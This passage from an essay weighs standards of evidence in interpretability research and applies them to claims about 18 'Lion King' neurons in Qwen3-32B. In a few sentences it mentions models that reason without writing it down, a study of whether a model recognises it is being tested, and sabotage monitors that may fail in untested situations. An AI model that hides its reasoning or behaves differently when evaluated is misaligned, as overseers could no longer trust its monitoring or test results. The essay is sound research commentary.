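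In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) use an example to show why uniqueness can matter. A model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to choose a gender and writes "El doctor". Researchers find a neuron that determines this choice. In the training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, so the neuron may represent "doctor" or "male". Changing the neuron has the same effect either way, but only the first interpretation means that the model infers gender from a profession.

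Requiring a unique explanation is probably too strict, because even tiny networks have many perfect explanations, and some competing explanations describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail. A more reasonable standard is that all the surviving explanations agree on the part someone intends to rely on. If 15 circuits fit equally well and all include a certain attention head, an auditor can have some confidence that the head is involved without choosing among the circuits.

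The second position is that an explanation needs only to predict what a network will do and let people control it. Lee and colleagues are closer to this view, and want claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Tigges and colleagues provide evidence of both prediction and control for neurons. Given only a short description of a neuron, a model could predict with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. Texts written from the descriptions also made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection. The second result is more impressive, because the 95 percent comes from a comparison with random text, where even a vague description such as "children's films" might do well.

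Predicting when a neuron fires is also different from knowing what it does. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in a Llama model that pushes the output toward "John" on two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the neuron's activity does not include the name.

Predictions can also fail in new settings. Lee and colleagues cite a feature associated with refusing requests that researchers found in chat-formatted text, but that did not generalise to ordinary web text. A defender of the second position can fairly reply that this was simply a failed prediction and that the remedy is to test more widely. But rival explanations make different predictions in exactly the settings that nobody has tested yet.

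Supporters of the third position judge work on a model's internals by its results on practical tasks. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly relevant to the safety of advanced AI. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described measuring progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for those problems and can be tested on current models. One influence on him was Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises that it is being tested.

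This position avoids much of the difficulty with C, because a tool can work even if its inventors misunderstand why it works. Lan and colleagues object that someone still has to define "working" and check that the benchmark resembles real use.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had historically aimed to fully understand neural networks' mechanisms by breaking them into interpretable components, but over the past year had moved toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and toward describing models' cognition at other levels of abstraction.

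One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to catch problems by reading their output. Lindsey gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example. Another is a growing need to investigate misbehaviour, including attacks on real computer systems. Such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" or which features of the situation drove its decision. These are causal questions with competing answers, so a team that gives up on a complete explanation still needs good controls for the narrower explanations it offers.

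The practical standard works best when failures show up quickly. If a steering vector is meant to make a model more concise, users will notice when it stops working. But with a monitor for rare sabotage, the cases that matter most may never appear in testing. Its users have to assume that it will work in untested situations, and whether it does may depend on which explanation is right.

### The "Lion King" neurons assessed

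The riddle about the Pride Lands is one demonstration in a long essay, and Yavuz notes that the essay's broader claims do not depend on it. It is still a good test case for these standards. H is again the claim that the 18 neurons carry the model's information about *The Lion King* and that the model needs that information to answer "Scar".

According to Yavuz, the group of neurons came from an attribution graph, which estimates how much each part of a model contributes to an answer. Neurons chosen this way are likely to matter for the answer whatever they represent, so the main effect is weaker evidence for H than it first appears. The only control Yavuz describes is the random neurons, which were not chosen for their contribution. The plausibilities below are rough judgments.

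| Rival explanation | Plausibility beforehand | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Removing any 18 neurons from those layers changes the answer | Low | Random removal left "Scar" at 0.91 |
| Removing any 18 neurons that contribute strongly to the answer changes it | High | No test reported |
| The neurons respond to a broader subject, such as Disney films | Moderate | No test reported |
| The neurons supply a steady signal, whatever the question | Moderate | Indirect evidence against |
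| The neurons help with any two-step question | Moderate | Indirect evidence against |

The indirect evidence comes from Yavuz's experiments on smaller models, which used different neurons. In Qwen3-1.7B, replacing neurons' values with those from another two-step question did about as much damage as setting them to zero, so the neurons were not just supplying a steady signal. In all three models, patching a group of neurons chosen for one question typically reduced the final answer's lead by 152 to 189 percent on that question, but by only 9 to 18 percent on others.

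Researchers should test the rival explanation that a neuron responds to a broader subject than its label suggests, because neurons often do. Cammarata mentions a "Titanic" neuron that also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines.

The random control adds little. Suppose the starting probabilities are 0.30 for H, 0.05 for the first rival, 0.35 for the other four rivals together, and 0.30 for C. If the control is as accurate as in the earlier examples, the control's failure raises the probability of H only to 0.31.

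H, as stated, also does not predict the answer "Simba". Yavuz zeroed groups of 12 neurons in Qwen3-1.7B on 11 two-step questions, including one about *The Lion King*. On seven of the questions, the model then gave the intermediate answer, such as "Simba" or "Kenya". Zeroing neurons adds no information about Simba, and it typically raised the intermediate answer's score only slightly while greatly lowering the final answer's score. Yavuz had selected the neurons to reduce the gap between those two answers, so they are not a neutral sample, but the results still support the suspicion that a weakened model answers "Simba" by default.

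A better experiment would give the model equally difficult riddles about *The Lion King* and another animated film, and remove the same 18 neurons each time. Under H, only the answers about *The Lion King* should get worse. If that pattern has a probability of 0.8 under H and an average probability of 0.2 under the alternatives, finding it would raise the probability of H from 0.31 to about 0.64.

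Even then, the demonstration would not show what activates the 18 neurons, how later layers use them, whether all 18 are needed, or what keeps the probability of "Scar" at 0.24 after their removal.

The search for other accounts has barely begun. Cammarata's essay dates only from October 2026. Yavuz responded in November but could not test the 18 neurons themselves, because the 32-billion-parameter model did not fit in the available memory. So the lack of an established rival account is almost no evidence against C.

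At most, this evidence shows that Qwen3-32B's answer to this riddle depends far more on these 18 neurons than on the random ones removed for comparison. The 18 neurons may well carry information about *The Lion King*, and that is worth testing. But an auditor who saw all 18 inactive could not rule out that the model was using information about the film.
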